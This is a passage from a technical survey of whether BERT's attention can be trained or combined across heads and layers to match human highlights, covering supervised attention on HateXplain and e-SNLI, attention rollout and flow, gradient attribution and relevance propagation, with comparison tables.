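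The first reason makes the results easy to compare with work in the debate that Jain and Wallace started, but it does not make recurrent encoders a better model of BERT's behavior. The second is a finding about BERT, but the paper gives no models, datasets or scores to support it. Nguyen's doctoral thesis may describe these trials. Nguyen's website gives its topic as the plausibility of attention-based explanations and its expected defense date as October 11, 2024.

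Results from other groups only partly support the remark. Last-layer attention was close to chance in Chen and colleagues' news-bias models, but it usually found the misspelled word in Stevens and Su's. The best head of Fernandes and colleagues' movie-review model matched the highlights fairly well. Whether a single head can serve as an explanation seems to depend on the task. The remark also appears to concern attention trained without direct supervision, so it does not rule out training a head to match human highlights.

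A recurrent classifier also has only one attention map to supervise, which makes an unsuccessful result easier to interpret, although Nguyen and colleagues do not give this as a reason. With BERT, such a result might only mean that the researcher chose the wrong head.

In the 2022 and 2023 models, everything the classifier receives passes through the supervised attention weights. In BERT, one head could satisfy the penalty while the other heads and the residual connections carry the evidence for the label. Supervising a recurrent model therefore tests more directly whether attention can be both plausible and useful for classification. The test is still incomplete because the BiLSTM can move evidence between positions before the attention layer.

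Depth is also easy to vary in a BiLSTM trained from scratch. BERT-base's twelve layers were pretrained together, so removing seven would change far more than the amount of mixing between tokens.

### What the same group found in BERT

The closest published substitute for the missing trials is *Géométrie de l'auto-attention en classification* (Fosse, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), which studies the vectors inside BERT-base on the same three datasets but does not compare attention with human highlights. For e-SNLI, the average cosine similarity between the token vectors of one input rose from .08 at the bottom of the fine-tuned model to .69 at the top, and half of the final value came from the last four layers. The vectors aligned in a direction that depended on the predicted class.

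Fosse and colleagues conclude that attention is unlikely to identify a few explanatory tokens. They argue that if all token vectors point in nearly the same direction, so do the keys computed from them, which makes the attention weights almost equal. But a similarity of .69 is not enough to guarantee nearly equal weights. Suppose a query and two keys each have a length of 8, which is typical for vectors of 64 numbers with a variance of 1. One key points in the same direction as the query, and the other has a cosine of .69 with the query. Dividing the dot products by 8 gives scores of 8 and 5.5, which softmax converts to weights of about .92 and .08.

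Direct observations of BERT also contradict the prediction of nearly equal weights. Kovaleva and colleagues found that the largest weights in the last-layer [CLS] row were on [SEP] or punctuation in every task they examined. Attention to [SEP] is no better an explanation than equal attention to all words, but it has a different cause. A head that puts surplus weight on [SEP] might still respond to the right words when they are present.

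Nguyen and colleagues also cite their group's earlier paper, *Une étude statistique des plongements dans les modèles transformers pour le français* (Fosse, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022), for the claim that deep models have uniform attention maps. That paper studied two French BERT-style models and likewise found that the token vectors align in the last layers after fine-tuning, but it measured the vectors, not the attention weights.

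Another reason for caution about the group's BERT experiments is that the fine-tuned BERT in the 2023 study was only 40.1% accurate on HateXplain's three classes, compared with 61.1% for a small model with one attention head and no pretraining. Mathew and colleagues obtained far higher accuracy with BERT on the same dataset. If the preliminary trials used a model that had similarly failed to learn the task, its attention would look implausible regardless of what BERT's heads can do. The 2023 model's accuracy was normal on the other two datasets, at 93.6% on Yelp-Hat and 88.7% on e-SNLI.

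The small one-head model provides the more useful evidence about attention training. Fosse and colleagues applied the entropy penalty to it and measured the average cosine similarity between the value vectors within each text. Entropy here is on a scale where equal weights apparently give 1:

| Dataset | Entropy, no penalty → λ = .1 | Similarity of values, no penalty → λ = .1 |
|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | .988 → .010 | .578 → .772 |
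| e-SNLI | .999 → .000 | .507 → .925 |
| Yelp-Hat | .47 → .07 | .303 → .483 |

The penalty concentrated attention on very few tokens, but at the same time the value vectors became more alike. If every value vector were the same vector $v$, the output would be

$$\sum_j \alpha_j v = v$$

for any attention weights. A map could then have all its weight on one word although the choice of word makes no difference. On e-SNLI, where the similarity reached .925, the model came fairly close to this. Supervision with human highlights might cause the same adjustment, and the result would be a convincing map of weights that hardly affect the prediction.

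### From deep BiLSTMs to transformers

Nguyen and colleagues infer from the depth experiment that plausible attention in deep transformers "remains doubtful". This is an extrapolation, because the experiment contains no transformer. A single BiLSTM layer also mixes information between words, and supervision still worked there. The question is how much mixing can occur before attention stops being plausible, and the number of layers is a poor measure of mixing across such different architectures.

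In BERT, mixing does not necessarily erase the distinctions that an attention layer relies on. Brunner and colleagues could still match nearly all of pretrained BERT's last-layer vectors to the right tokens. Fine-tuning makes the vectors more alike, so this argument may be weaker for the last layers of a classifier.

The stacked BiLSTMs also had attention only at the top, after the recurrent layers had mixed information across tokens. BERT has attention in every layer, and Fosse and colleagues suggest looking for an explanation in the early ones, before the vectors align too strongly. In Fernandes and colleagues' movie-review model, an average over all layers matched the highlights better than the last layer did, as one would expect if plausibility declines toward the top. But an early-layer map is further from the classifier, so it may be more plausible without showing what decided the label.

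The 2023 BiLSTM also differs from BERT in how its attention can learn, because it uses the same hidden vector as both key and value. Training that changes the vector at "dull" to attract more attention also changes what "dull" contributes to the classifier. A BERT head has separate matrices for queries, keys and values, so it can learn to attend to "dull" without changing the vector it passes on. Supervision could therefore succeed in a BERT head even after several layers of mixing, but the separation also makes it easier to produce a plausible attention map that has little to do with the prediction. Eilertsen and colleagues later trained a single head in layer 8 to match human highlights.

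## Training BERT's own attention to match human highlights

Nguyen and colleagues' stacked BiLSTMs could only suggest what attention supervision would do in BERT. A direct comparison would train both kinds of model on the same highlights, and Mathew and colleagues had made one when they introduced HateXplain. They trained BERT-base and a BiLSTM with a single attention layer, each once on the labels alone and once with attention supervision:

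| Model and training | AUPRC | Token F1 | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, labels only | .643 | .369 | .621 | .278 | .001 |
| BiLSTM, labels and highlights | .841 | .506 | .629 | .281 | .039 |
| BERT, labels only | .778 | .497 | .690 | .447 | .057 |
| BERT, labels and highlights | .626 | .411 | .698 | .424 | .160 |

Supervision made the BiLSTM's attention much more plausible and BERT's much less so. Without supervision, however, BERT's attention matched the human highlights better than the BiLSTM's, so twelve layers of mixing had not made it implausible.

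### The drop in HateXplain's BERT

In BERT, Mathew and colleagues supervised the last layer's [CLS] row in 1, 6 or 12 heads. To make the target, they averaged the annotators' highlights and applied a softmax with a temperature, which controls how much weight goes to the highlighted words. If every annotator highlights "painfully dull" in the five-word review, a temperature of 1 gives those two words .32 each and the other three .12 each. A temperature of .2 gives the two words about .495 each. In normal posts, which have no highlights, every token gets the same target weight. With $t_i$ as the target and $H$ as the number of supervised heads, the loss is

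$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \frac{\lambda}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big(-\sum_i t_i \log \alpha_i^{(h)}\Big).$$

The second term is a cross-entropy, which is smallest when a head's weights equal the target. Mathew and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 100, the largest of six values they tried, choosing it for classification performance rather than for the plausibility of the maps. To compute token F1, they selected the five highest-weighted tokens in each post.

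Nothing in this design explains why training toward the highlights should move BERT's attention away from them. Mathew and colleagues also report that a larger $\lambda$ made the supervised models' attention more plausible, which is hard to reconcile with a drop below ordinary BERT at the largest value. Mehra, Subramaniam and Kundu (2022), in *Exploring Hate Speech Detection with HateXplain and BERT*, trained the supervised BERT again and got a very different result:

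| λ | AUPRC | Token F1 | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .001 | .685 | .445 | .669 | .415 | .122 |
| 1 | .840 | .554 | .686 | .607 | .135 |
| 10 | .842 | .553 | .685 | .592 | .112 |
| 100 | .868 | .567 | .689 | .585 | .070 |

The first row is close to an ordinary BERT because $\lambda = .001$ adds almost no supervision. Mathew and colleagues got an AUPRC of .626 with $\lambda = 100$, while Mehra and colleagues got .868 with the same $\lambda$. Mehra and colleagues also report five supervised models with other targets or with the names of targeted groups masked, and none scored below .819. The original .626 is therefore probably an outlier, though the cause is unclear. Mathew and colleagues don't report how many heads they supervised in the final BERT, or whether they read the map from those heads alone.

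Their recurrent result has held up better. *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (Tchuente Mondjo, 2026) used a second recurrent layer to compute the attention weights, so that neighboring words would get similar weights, and reports an AUPRC of .823. On HateXplain, supervised BERT can apparently match the highlights about as well as supervised BiLSTMs.

### Training a single head

Eilertsen and colleagues supervised only one of BERT's 144 heads, head 7 of layer 8. They count from 0, so three more layers follow this one. Their loss is

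$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\alpha_i - r_i)^2 ,$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens, $\alpha_i$ is the head's weight from [CLS] to token $i$, and $r_i$ is 1 for highlighted tokens and 0 for the rest. The second term applies only to hateful and offensive posts with highlights, so the head has no target on normal posts.

Softmax weights can't reach such a target, but the penalty still has the right minimum, which is equal weights on the highlighted tokens and 0 everywhere else. These are some of the results for different values of $\lambda$:

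| λ | Macro F1 on the labels | IoU F1 | Token precision | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .671 | .019 | .265 | .122 |
| .05 | .670 | .397 | .831 | .540 |
| 1 | .685 | .503 | .919 | .619 |
| 10 | .683 | .537 | .938 | .648 |
| 100 | .694 | .572 | .942 | .678 |

Eilertsen and colleagues use $\lambda = 10$ for their main results. Averaged over five random seeds, the IoU F1 is .539 and the token F1 is .651. Classification performance hardly changes with $\lambda$. The macro F1 has a standard deviation of .010 across seeds, so the small differences in the table are not evidence that supervision helps or hurts classification.

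Most of the change in attention has already happened at $\lambda = .05$. In a 23-token post with five highlighted tokens, moving from equal weights on all tokens to a perfect map lowers the penalty by .06, which lowers the total loss by .003 at this $\lambda$. This small reduction was enough to raise token F1 from .122 to .540. The label loss seems to counteract the change very little, as one would expect if the classifier does not much depend on where this head attends.

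The choice of head also hardly matters. Eilertsen and colleagues report that their method works about equally well in layers 6 to 11 and in every head. Their supplementary tables support a slightly narrower claim, because the team tested single heads only in layer 8. Token F1 ranged from .648 to .657 across those heads, and from .639 to .650 across the six layers when they supervised the average over all heads. Heads 5 and 6 have identical scores on all four measures, so one of those rows may be a copying error. Either way, the differences are about as small as those between random seeds.

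This qualifies the view of Nguyen and colleagues that there is "little hope" of finding a plausible head in BERT. Without supervision, heads differ widely in how well they match human highlights, but a developer with enough highlights can apparently train almost any head in the later layers to match them.

### Why the untrained head scored so low

The rise from .122 looks less dramatic next to Mathew and colleagues' ordinary BERT, which had a token F1 of .497 without supervision. The scores differ partly because Eilertsen and colleagues chose their head for its results after supervision, so there was no reason to expect it to match the highlights beforehand. Heads in the middle layers often attend mainly to special tokens, and in one Portuguese example the untrained head put .633 of its weight on [CLS].

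How words are selected probably matters too. Mathew and colleagues always selected five tokens. Picking five at random from a 23-token post with 5.5 highlighted tokens would give a token F1 of about .22, so the untrained head did worse than chance by this standard. But its precision of .265 is close to the share of tokens that people highlighted, so the low score must come from selecting very few words, perhaps because the special tokens received most of the attention weight. In the Portuguese model, the untrained head scored exactly 0.

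In *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales*, Vargas, Trager and colleagues (2026) report a token F1 of .846 for unsupervised attention in the same Portuguese model on the same collection of comments. They used the last layer and highlights of moral reasons, but those differences can hardly explain a gap between 0 and .846. Their scoring is probably too lenient, because a multilingual BERT that classified only 53.4% of the comments correctly got an even higher token F1 of .883.

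Eilertsen and colleagues also state that their IoU F1 is 2.4 times that of the best earlier model, the supervised BiLSTM. The two groups seem to compute this measure differently. In Mehra and colleagues' runs, which follow HateXplain, token F1 is .567 and IoU F1 is .142. In the table above, token F1 is slightly lower, at .540, but IoU F1 is much higher, at .397. HateXplain's version compares individual spans, so a single selected token does not count as a match for a two-word phrase.

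The trained head scored .753 on AUPRC, which doesn't depend on a cutoff. That is slightly below the .778 of Mathew and colleagues' ordinary BERT and well below the .841 of their supervised BiLSTM. The results show that training can greatly improve one arbitrary head, but not that the head becomes more plausible than BERT's usual last-layer map.

### Annotators who disagree

All of these scores depend on how researchers merge the highlights of several people. On HateXplain, Muscato and colleagues found that two annotators' highlights have an average overlap (intersection over union) of only .35. They trained the same head as Eilertsen and colleagues toward different merged targets, in English and on Portuguese comments that two experts had annotated:

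| Target | English token F1 | English AUPRC | Portuguese token F1 | Portuguese AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens that a majority highlighted | .651 | .753 | .745 | .831 |
| Tokens that anyone highlighted | .612 | .764 | .556 | .763 |
| Randomly sampled tokens | .635 | .681 | .535 | .694 |
| Graded by agreement, cross-entropy | .474 | .725 | .322 | .663 |
| Graded by agreement, KL divergence | .681 | .798 | .655 | .814 |

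A graded target with the KL divergence worked best in English, and the majority target worked best in Portuguese, where the annotators agreed more. Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer targets generally help on subjective tasks. The table supports this only weakly. For a fixed target, cross-entropy and KL divergence differ by a constant,

$$-\sum_i t_i \log \alpha_i = \text{KL}(t \,\|\, \alpha) + H(t),$$

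where $H(t)$ is the entropy of the target, which training cannot change. The two losses should therefore push the weights in the same direction. Yet token F1 differs by .21 in English and .33 in Portuguese. Chance or a detail such as normalization must be responsible, and either could also explain the differences between the targets, since each model was trained with only one random seed.

Another problem with the English comparison is that its majority row uses the scores that Eilertsen and colleagues published for the [CLS] row, while the other English models apparently use the average over all query rows. The good score for randomly sampled tokens is also odd, because no model could learn to predict a random selection from the whole post. The researchers presumably sampled from words that at least one annotator had highlighted.

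In Mehra and colleagues' last-layer experiments, the choice of target highlights mattered less. With $\lambda$ at 100, AUPRC was .868 for averaged highlights, .858 for words that anyone highlighted and .819 for words that everyone highlighted. But accuracy was higher with the words everyone highlighted (.700) than with the words anyone highlighted (.680). A narrower target may give the classifier cleaner evidence while leaving out words that some people consider part of the reason.

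### Supervision that improves the classifier

In the hate-speech experiments, supervision changed the attention maps far more than the predictions. Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, wanted to improve the predictions. They trained BERT on e-SNLI's sentence pairs and supervised the last layer's [CLS] row. Their target divides the weight equally among the relevant words, so it sums to 1 as attention does. For a head with weights $\alpha_i$, the penalty is

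$$\sum_i (\alpha_i - d_i)^2, \qquad d_i = \frac{r_i}{\sum_k r_k}.$$

They averaged two such targets, one from the highlighted words and one from the words in the annotators' written explanations. When annotators had highlighted words only in the hypothesis, the target came from the written explanation alone, so that the model would attend to both sentences.

They first supervised each of the twelve heads separately, then chose the ones that helped accuracy most. Supervising the best three worked better than supervising all twelve. Stacey and colleagues suggest that heads do different jobs and that forcing all of them to attend to the same words interferes with some of those jobs. The table gives average accuracy over 25 random seeds:

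| Test set | Ordinary BERT | Three supervised heads | 
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.77% | 90.17% |
| SNLI-hard (pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong) | 79.36% | 80.15% |
| MNLI, matched | 72.28% | 73.19% |
| HANS (pairs built to defeat grammatical shortcuts) | 56.83% | 58.42% |

The gains are small but statistically significant. To check that they came from the highlights, Stacey and colleagues shuffled the target weights within each sentence and retrained the model. Accuracy on SNLI fell to 89.50%, below that of ordinary BERT. So the words the heads attended to affected the predictions, at least during training. This is the best evidence so far that supervised attention can be connected to what a BERT classifier does.

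Supervision also affected layers that it did not target. In the second-to-last layer, the share of [CLS]'s attention on the premise rose from 31.1% in ordinary BERT to 54.8% after training with three supervised heads in the last layer. Rearranging only the weights of those three heads would not have caused this change. This share is a coarse measure and doesn't show that the earlier layers focus on the highlighted words.

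With supervision, the heads improved at finding the highlighted words. Their token F1 rose from .50 to .69 in the hypothesis and from almost 0 to .57 in the premise. A recurrent model that other researchers had trained to label both the highlighted words and the sentence pairs scored slightly lower (.65 and .56). The supervised heads could be explaining the prediction, but they could also just have learned to recognize the kind of word that people highlight.

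### Why supervision works in some studies and not in others

The clearest failure is that of Chen and colleagues, whose supervised [CLS] rows became less plausible in both BERT models for news bias. The main experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Supervised weights | Penalty and λ | Plausibility before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathew and colleagues | Last layer; 1, 6 or 12 heads | Cross-entropy, 100 | AUPRC .778 → .626 |
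| Mehra and colleagues | Last layer | Cross-entropy, 100 | AUPRC .685 → .868 |
| Eilertsen and colleagues | Layer 8, head 7 | Squared error, 10 | Token F1 .122 → .648 |
| Stacey and colleagues | Last layer, 3 heads | Squared error, 1 | Token F1 .50 → .69 (hypothesis) |
| Chen and colleagues, BERT-base | Last layer | Squared error on rescaled weights, .5 | AUROC .523 → .476 |

Supervising the last layer worked for Stacey and colleagues and for Mehra and colleagues, so the choice of layer does not explain the failure. Their results also count against the idea that a deep model's attention is too mixed to supervise.

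The weight of the penalty is not a good explanation either, because supervision worked with penalties whose effects on the loss differed nearly a thousandfold. The penalties have different scales, so their values of $\lambda$ are not comparable, but their effects on the loss are. In the 23-token post with five highlighted tokens, moving from equal attention weights to a perfect map lowers the total loss by about .16 with Stacey and colleagues' settings and .6 with Eilertsen and colleagues'. With cross-entropy and a $\lambda$ of 100, it lowers the loss by about 150 if the target puts all its weight on the highlighted tokens.

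Normalization is a more likely cause. In the earlier 31-token example, which used Chen and colleagues' rescaled weights, a row that peaked on one wrong token had a lower penalty than a row that ranked both highlighted tokens first. If the weights sum to 1, as in Eilertsen and colleagues' loss, the row with the wrong peak has a penalty of .097 and the other row .056, so training no longer favors the wrong peak.

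The news-bias data also had much shorter highlights and far fewer training examples. Annotators highlighted about 6% of the tokens, compared with 23% in HateXplain. After the split, Chen and colleagues had roughly 970 biased training sentences, while HateXplain has about 9,000 hateful and offensive training posts and Stacey and colleagues trained on 550,152 sentence pairs. The task may also be harder, because a slur is nearly always part of the reason for a hate label, while a word like "radical" signals bias in only some news sentences. Retraining the news-bias models with weights that sum to 1 would show how much of the failure came from the penalty.

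### What deletion tests show about a trained head

Supervision produces heads that match human highlights, but such a head explains a decision only if the model used the highlighted words. Eilertsen and colleagues offer deletion tests as evidence of faithfulness. Comprehensiveness, the drop in predicted probability when the words selected as the explanation are deleted, is .417 for their model and .447 for Mathew and colleagues' ordinary BERT. Sufficiency, the drop when only those words are kept, is −.013 for their model and .057 for ordinary BERT. Their model therefore does slightly worse on the first test, where higher is better, and better on the second, where lower is better.

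The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different models, and Eilertsen and colleagues don't report deletion scores for their own model without supervision. The number of deleted words may also differ. The trained head's precision of .937 and recall of .579 imply that it selects about 3.4 tokens per post, while Mathew and colleagues deleted five. If the deletion test removed only those selected tokens, a score of .417 would be quite good.

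Results from other comparisons are mixed. As supervision increased, comprehensiveness rose from .415 to .585 in Mehra and colleagues' models but fell from .173 to .153 in Vargas and colleagues' Portuguese models. The result can also depend on how researchers delete words. Muscato and colleagues compared ordinary comprehensiveness with a version that weakens each token in proportion to its weight. Across their models, the correlation between the two measures was .41 in English and .01 in Portuguese.

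Another weakness of sufficiency is that the same highlights can look insufficient or nearly perfect, depending on whether the model was trained on highlighted text alone. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) tested BERT on only the words or sentences that people had highlighted. Accuracy rose from 68% to 74% on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, but fell on e-SNLI. After they also trained BERT on such fragments, e-SNLI accuracy was close to 100%. They attribute this mostly to clues in the highlighting itself, because the instructions to annotators depended on the label.

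Even a flawless deletion test could not show whether the trained head explains the prediction, because deleting a slur removes it from the input to all 144 heads. If the prediction changes, it depended on the slur, but possibly through other heads. A list of slurs written without looking at the model could get the same score. Such a list may be useful to a moderator, but it describes hateful posts in general rather than how this classifier reached its decision.

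### Signs that the head labels words

Some of the published examples look more like labeling than explanation. In one post that annotators considered normal, the writer affectionately used a reclaimed slur. Eilertsen and colleagues' model correctly classified the post as normal, while the trained head put 99% of its attention on the two pieces of the slur. They take this as a sign that supervision helps the model focus on relevant features. But if the attention map is read as an explanation, it implies that the post is harmless because of the slur. A simpler account is that the head learned to find slurs in hateful and offensive posts and does the same in normal posts, for which it had no training target.

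Another post compares refugees to rabid foxes, and its correct label is hate speech. The trained head highlights the comparison, as the annotators did. The model still predicts "offensive", with a probability of .60 against .39 for hate speech. Ordinary BERT gave hate speech only .07, so the prediction moved in the right direction. But a reader who saw only the highlights would probably assume that the model had classified the post as hate speech.

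Mathew and colleagues also explained each model with LIME, which scores words by their effect on the prediction instead of by attention. If supervision had made the model rely more on the highlighted words, both maps should have moved toward the highlights. In the BiLSTM, the AUPRC rose by .198 for the attention map but only .035 for the LIME map. In BERT, it fell by .152 for the attention map and .025 for the LIME map. Supervision therefore changed the attention maps' scores about six times as much as the LIME maps' scores. LIME is only an estimate, and Mehra and colleagues could not reproduce the BERT run, but the BiLSTM shows the same pattern.

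### An experiment that would decide

A better test would keep the text fixed and change only the trained head's output. Researchers could take a hateful post that the model classifies correctly, mask the highlighted words, and run the model again. They would then restore the output that the trained head had at [CLS] on the original post, leaving everything else as it was in the masked run. Chen and colleagues used this method, called head patching, on news sentences.

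Suppose the probability of "hateful" is .90 on the original post and .30 on the masked one. If restoring the head's original output raises it to .80, most of the highlighted words' effect on the prediction passes through that head. If it rises only to .31, the head attends to the words but the model uses them through other routes. Running the same test on the layer's other heads, and on the same head in a model trained without highlights, would show whether supervision gave the head a larger role. The head's output could matter even if its attention weights were misleading, so a separate test should move weight from a highlighted word to an unimportant one and check whether the prediction changes.

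A second experiment could test the map when the classifier labels posts for different reasons than people do. Researchers could insert a harmless word, such as "yesterday", into most hateful training posts but few normal ones, and leave the human highlights unchanged. If the classifier then labels normal posts as hateful whenever they contain "yesterday", it has learned the shortcut, and a faithful map would have to highlight that word. But the penalty trains the head not to highlight it, much as Pruthi and colleagues trained BERT to keep its attention off gender words that it was still using. If the trained head kept highlighting insults while "yesterday" decided the label, its map would be a poor explanation of the classifier, even if it was good at detecting the words people object to.

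## Explanations that combine heads and layers

Supervision can make one head match human highlights, but a BERT-base prediction also depends on 143 other heads and on the layers between them and the classifier. Several groups have therefore tried to combine many heads and layers into one map, mostly without retraining the model. The earliest methods use only the attention weights. Later ones add gradients or trace the class score back through the whole network.

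### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to estimate how much of each input word reaches [CLS] after several rounds of mixing. For each layer $l$, they average the weights of all heads into one matrix $W_l$. They then add an identity matrix $I$ for the residual connection and halve the sum so that each row still sums to 1. Rollout multiplies these matrices from the top layer $L$ down to the first:

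$$A_l = \tfrac12 W_l + \tfrac12 I, \qquad \text{rollout} = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1 .$$

The [CLS] row of the product is the map. Each entry is the sum of the weights of all paths from an input word to the final [CLS], where a path's weight is found by multiplying the weights along it.

Take a two-layer model and a text with only [CLS], "film" and "dull". In the first layer, [CLS] gives all its weight to "dull", "film" gives .5 to itself and .5 to "dull", and "dull" gives all its weight to itself. In the second layer, [CLS] gives .8 to "film" and .2 to "dull". With the identity term, that row becomes (.5, .4, .1), and the rollout is

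$$(.5,\; .4,\; .1)\begin{pmatrix} .5 & 0 & .5 \\ 0 & .75 & .25 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = (.25,\; .30,\; .45).$$

The last-layer map gives "film" four times as much weight as "dull", but rollout gives "dull" the highest score, .45. More than half of that score comes from information that [CLS] received from "dull" in the first layer and the residual connection carried forward.

Attention flow, their second method, treats the same weights as pipe capacities and finds the largest amount that could flow between [CLS] and each word. A path can carry no more than its narrowest pipe. In the example, "dull" can receive .5 through [CLS], .25 through "film" and .1 through its own position, for a total of .85, while "film" can receive .4. The method computes each word's flow separately, so the values need not sum to 1.

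Both methods make strong assumptions. Averaging treats all heads as equally important, even those the classifier doesn't need. Using only the weights assumes that all value vectors matter equally, although their lengths differ and they can cancel each other out. Giving the residual connection a fixed weight of one half ignores how much each layer changes a vector, and both methods leave out the feed-forward networks. The map is also the same for every class, so it can't distinguish evidence for "negative" from evidence for "positive".

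Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural, for example after "the key to the cabinets". They replaced each word in turn with a marker for unknown words and compared the effect on the prediction with the word's score. The rank correlation was .29 for last-layer attention, .71 for rollout and .70 for flow. But it was .69 for first-layer attention, so using the first layer instead of the last would have given nearly the same improvement.

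They compared the scores with gradients on DistilBERT fine-tuned for SST-2 and found correlations of .09 for last-layer attention, .13 for rollout and .14 for flow. With only 100 sentences, these differences are little more than noise. Rollout also performed near chance on the news-bias sentences. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compared explanations on image models and found that rollout gave nearly flat maps for a transformer and scored −.02 and −.12 on two measures of faithfulness, where higher is better.

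### Weighting attention by its effect on the output

Rollout can give [SEP] a large share even if [SEP] contributes almost nothing. Gradient-weighted attention, which Chen and colleagues used on news sentences, corrects this. For a head with output $z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$ and a class score $y$, it replaces each weight with

$$s_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = \alpha_{ij}\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_i} \cdot v_j\right).$$

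A large weight gets a low score if the value vector is short, if it points in a direction that later layers don't use, or if the prediction doesn't depend on this head. For example, a weight of .70 on [SEP] with a gradient of .01 scores .007, while a weight of .05 on "dull" with a gradient of 2 scores .10.

A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, so it can miss a weight that matters. Suppose that $y = \min(1, 2a)$ and the weight $a$ is .8. A small change in $a$ has no effect, so the gradient is 0, but removing the weight altogether would lower $y$ from 1 to 0. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, therefore average the gradient while they scale all the weights $A$ of a layer up from zero:

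$$\text{Attr}_h(A) = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(tA)}{\partial A_h}\, dt .$$

Here $F$ is the model's output, $A_h$ holds the weights of head $h$, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. In the example, the gradient is 2 until $t$ reaches .625 and 0 after that, so the score is .8 × 2 × .625 = 1, the full effect of the weight. Hao and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 steps.

In an MNLI example that BERT labeled a contradiction, connections with [SEP] had large attention weights but very low attribution. The connections between "don't" in one sentence and "I know" in the other had the highest attribution. Hao and colleagues also ranked whole heads. Removing the two heads with the highest attribution in every layer made accuracy collapse, while removing heads by average attention weight had a much smaller effect. When they kept only 10% of the heads on MNLI, accuracy was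 about 60% with their ranking and 40% with the gradient ranking of Michel and colleagues.

The best evidence that the model uses word patterns with high attribution scores comes from an attack in which Hao and colleagues inserted such patterns into other texts. Adding a single pattern to the premise lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI's entailment pairs from 82.87% to 0.8%.

The method still has two weaknesses. For most of the path from zero, the attention weights sum to less than 1, which never happens in normal use. Also, the scores are for pairs of positions within a layer, and in late layers the vectors at those positions already mix information from several tokens. Raw attention weights have the same problem.

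### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the class score and divides it among the inputs of the last layer in proportion to what each contributed. It then repeats this layer by layer down to the words. If $z_{ij}$ is what input $i$ contributes to output $j$, the basic rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\, R_j ,$$

with a small constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. Two inputs that contribute 3 and 1 to a score of 4 receive relevances of 3 and 1, so the total stays the same. Voita and colleagues used LRP to find the important heads in their translation models, but they stopped at the heads and did not continue to the words.

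Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, combined LRP with gradients and rollout. They compute the relevance $R_l$ of each attention weight in layer $l$, multiply it by the gradient $\nabla A_l$, keep only positive values and average over heads:

$$\bar A_l = I + \text{mean}_h\big[(\nabla A_l \odot R_l)^+\big], \qquad C = \bar A_L \bar A_{L-1} \cdots \bar A_1 .$$

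The map is the [CLS] row of $C$. Rollout has the same structure but uses plain attention weights in place of the bracketed term. Chefer and colleagues' map depends on the class because the gradient and the relevance both depend on it.

On movie reviews, their method matched human highlights better than rollout and last-layer attention did, whether they selected 10 words or 80. They also tested how well the method separated objects from the background on an image transformer. Last-layer attention had a pixel accuracy of 67.8%, rollout 73.5% and their full method 79.7%. Their method reached 78.3% with only the last layer, so most of the improvement over raw attention came from the gradients and relevance. Combining the layers added just 1.4 points.

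Later work changed how relevance passes through attention, which multiplies two computed quantities, the weights and the values. CP-LRP (Ali et al., 2022) holds the weights fixed and gives all the relevance to the values, so it does not explain why a head attended where it did. AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) gives half the relevance to the weights and passes that half back through the softmax to the queries and keys.

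Splitting relevance in half at each multiplication makes the explanation depend on how the program groups the factors. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. Computing it as (2 × 3) × 4 gives the factors relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while computing it as 2 × (3 × 4) gives them 12, 6 and 6. The paper reports the same problem in a small attention model without a softmax, where two equivalent versions of the model gave AttnLRP maps with a correlation of .79 instead of 1.

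Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier rules also lose the relevance of word order. BERT adds a learned position vector to each word's vector at the input. If one component of the sum is 3, with 2 from the word and 1 from the position, then a relevance of 6 is split into 4 for the word and 2 for the position. Their method adds the position's share to the token's score.

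The tests covered Llama language models and image transformers, but not BERT. For Llama 2 fine-tuned on IMDB, the method's perturbation score was .796, compared with .779 for AttnLRP. Relevance from positions alone scored .771, which seems surprisingly high for a sentiment task. This score also contains information about the words, because Llama applies positions by rotating the queries and keys, and the method computes position relevance from the relevance of those queries and keys.

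Researchers have not settled on one LRP rule for attention. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the graph of operations that a programming library records, so that it can work across architectures. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes DAVE, a 2026 method that holds the attention weights fixed, as CP-LRP does. The choice may matter little in some models. In *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), replacing AttnLRP with a fixed-attention rule produced rankings that correlated at .999 and .946 with the originals. The two approaches can differ much more in BERT.

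### Deletion tests of the combined maps

Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, compared twelve methods on BERT-base classifiers. They removed between 10% and 90% of the tokens, starting with the most important, and measured how far the predicted probability fell. These are some of the areas under the resulting curves, where higher is better:

| Method | Amazon | Yelp | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
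| Last-layer attention | .424 | .412 | .386 | .335 |
| Rollout | .327 | .282 | .329 | .339 |
| Attention × gradient | .054 | .045 | .109 | .075 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | .461 | .473 | .432 | .458 |
| Contrast-CAT | .703 | .687 | .654 | .738 |

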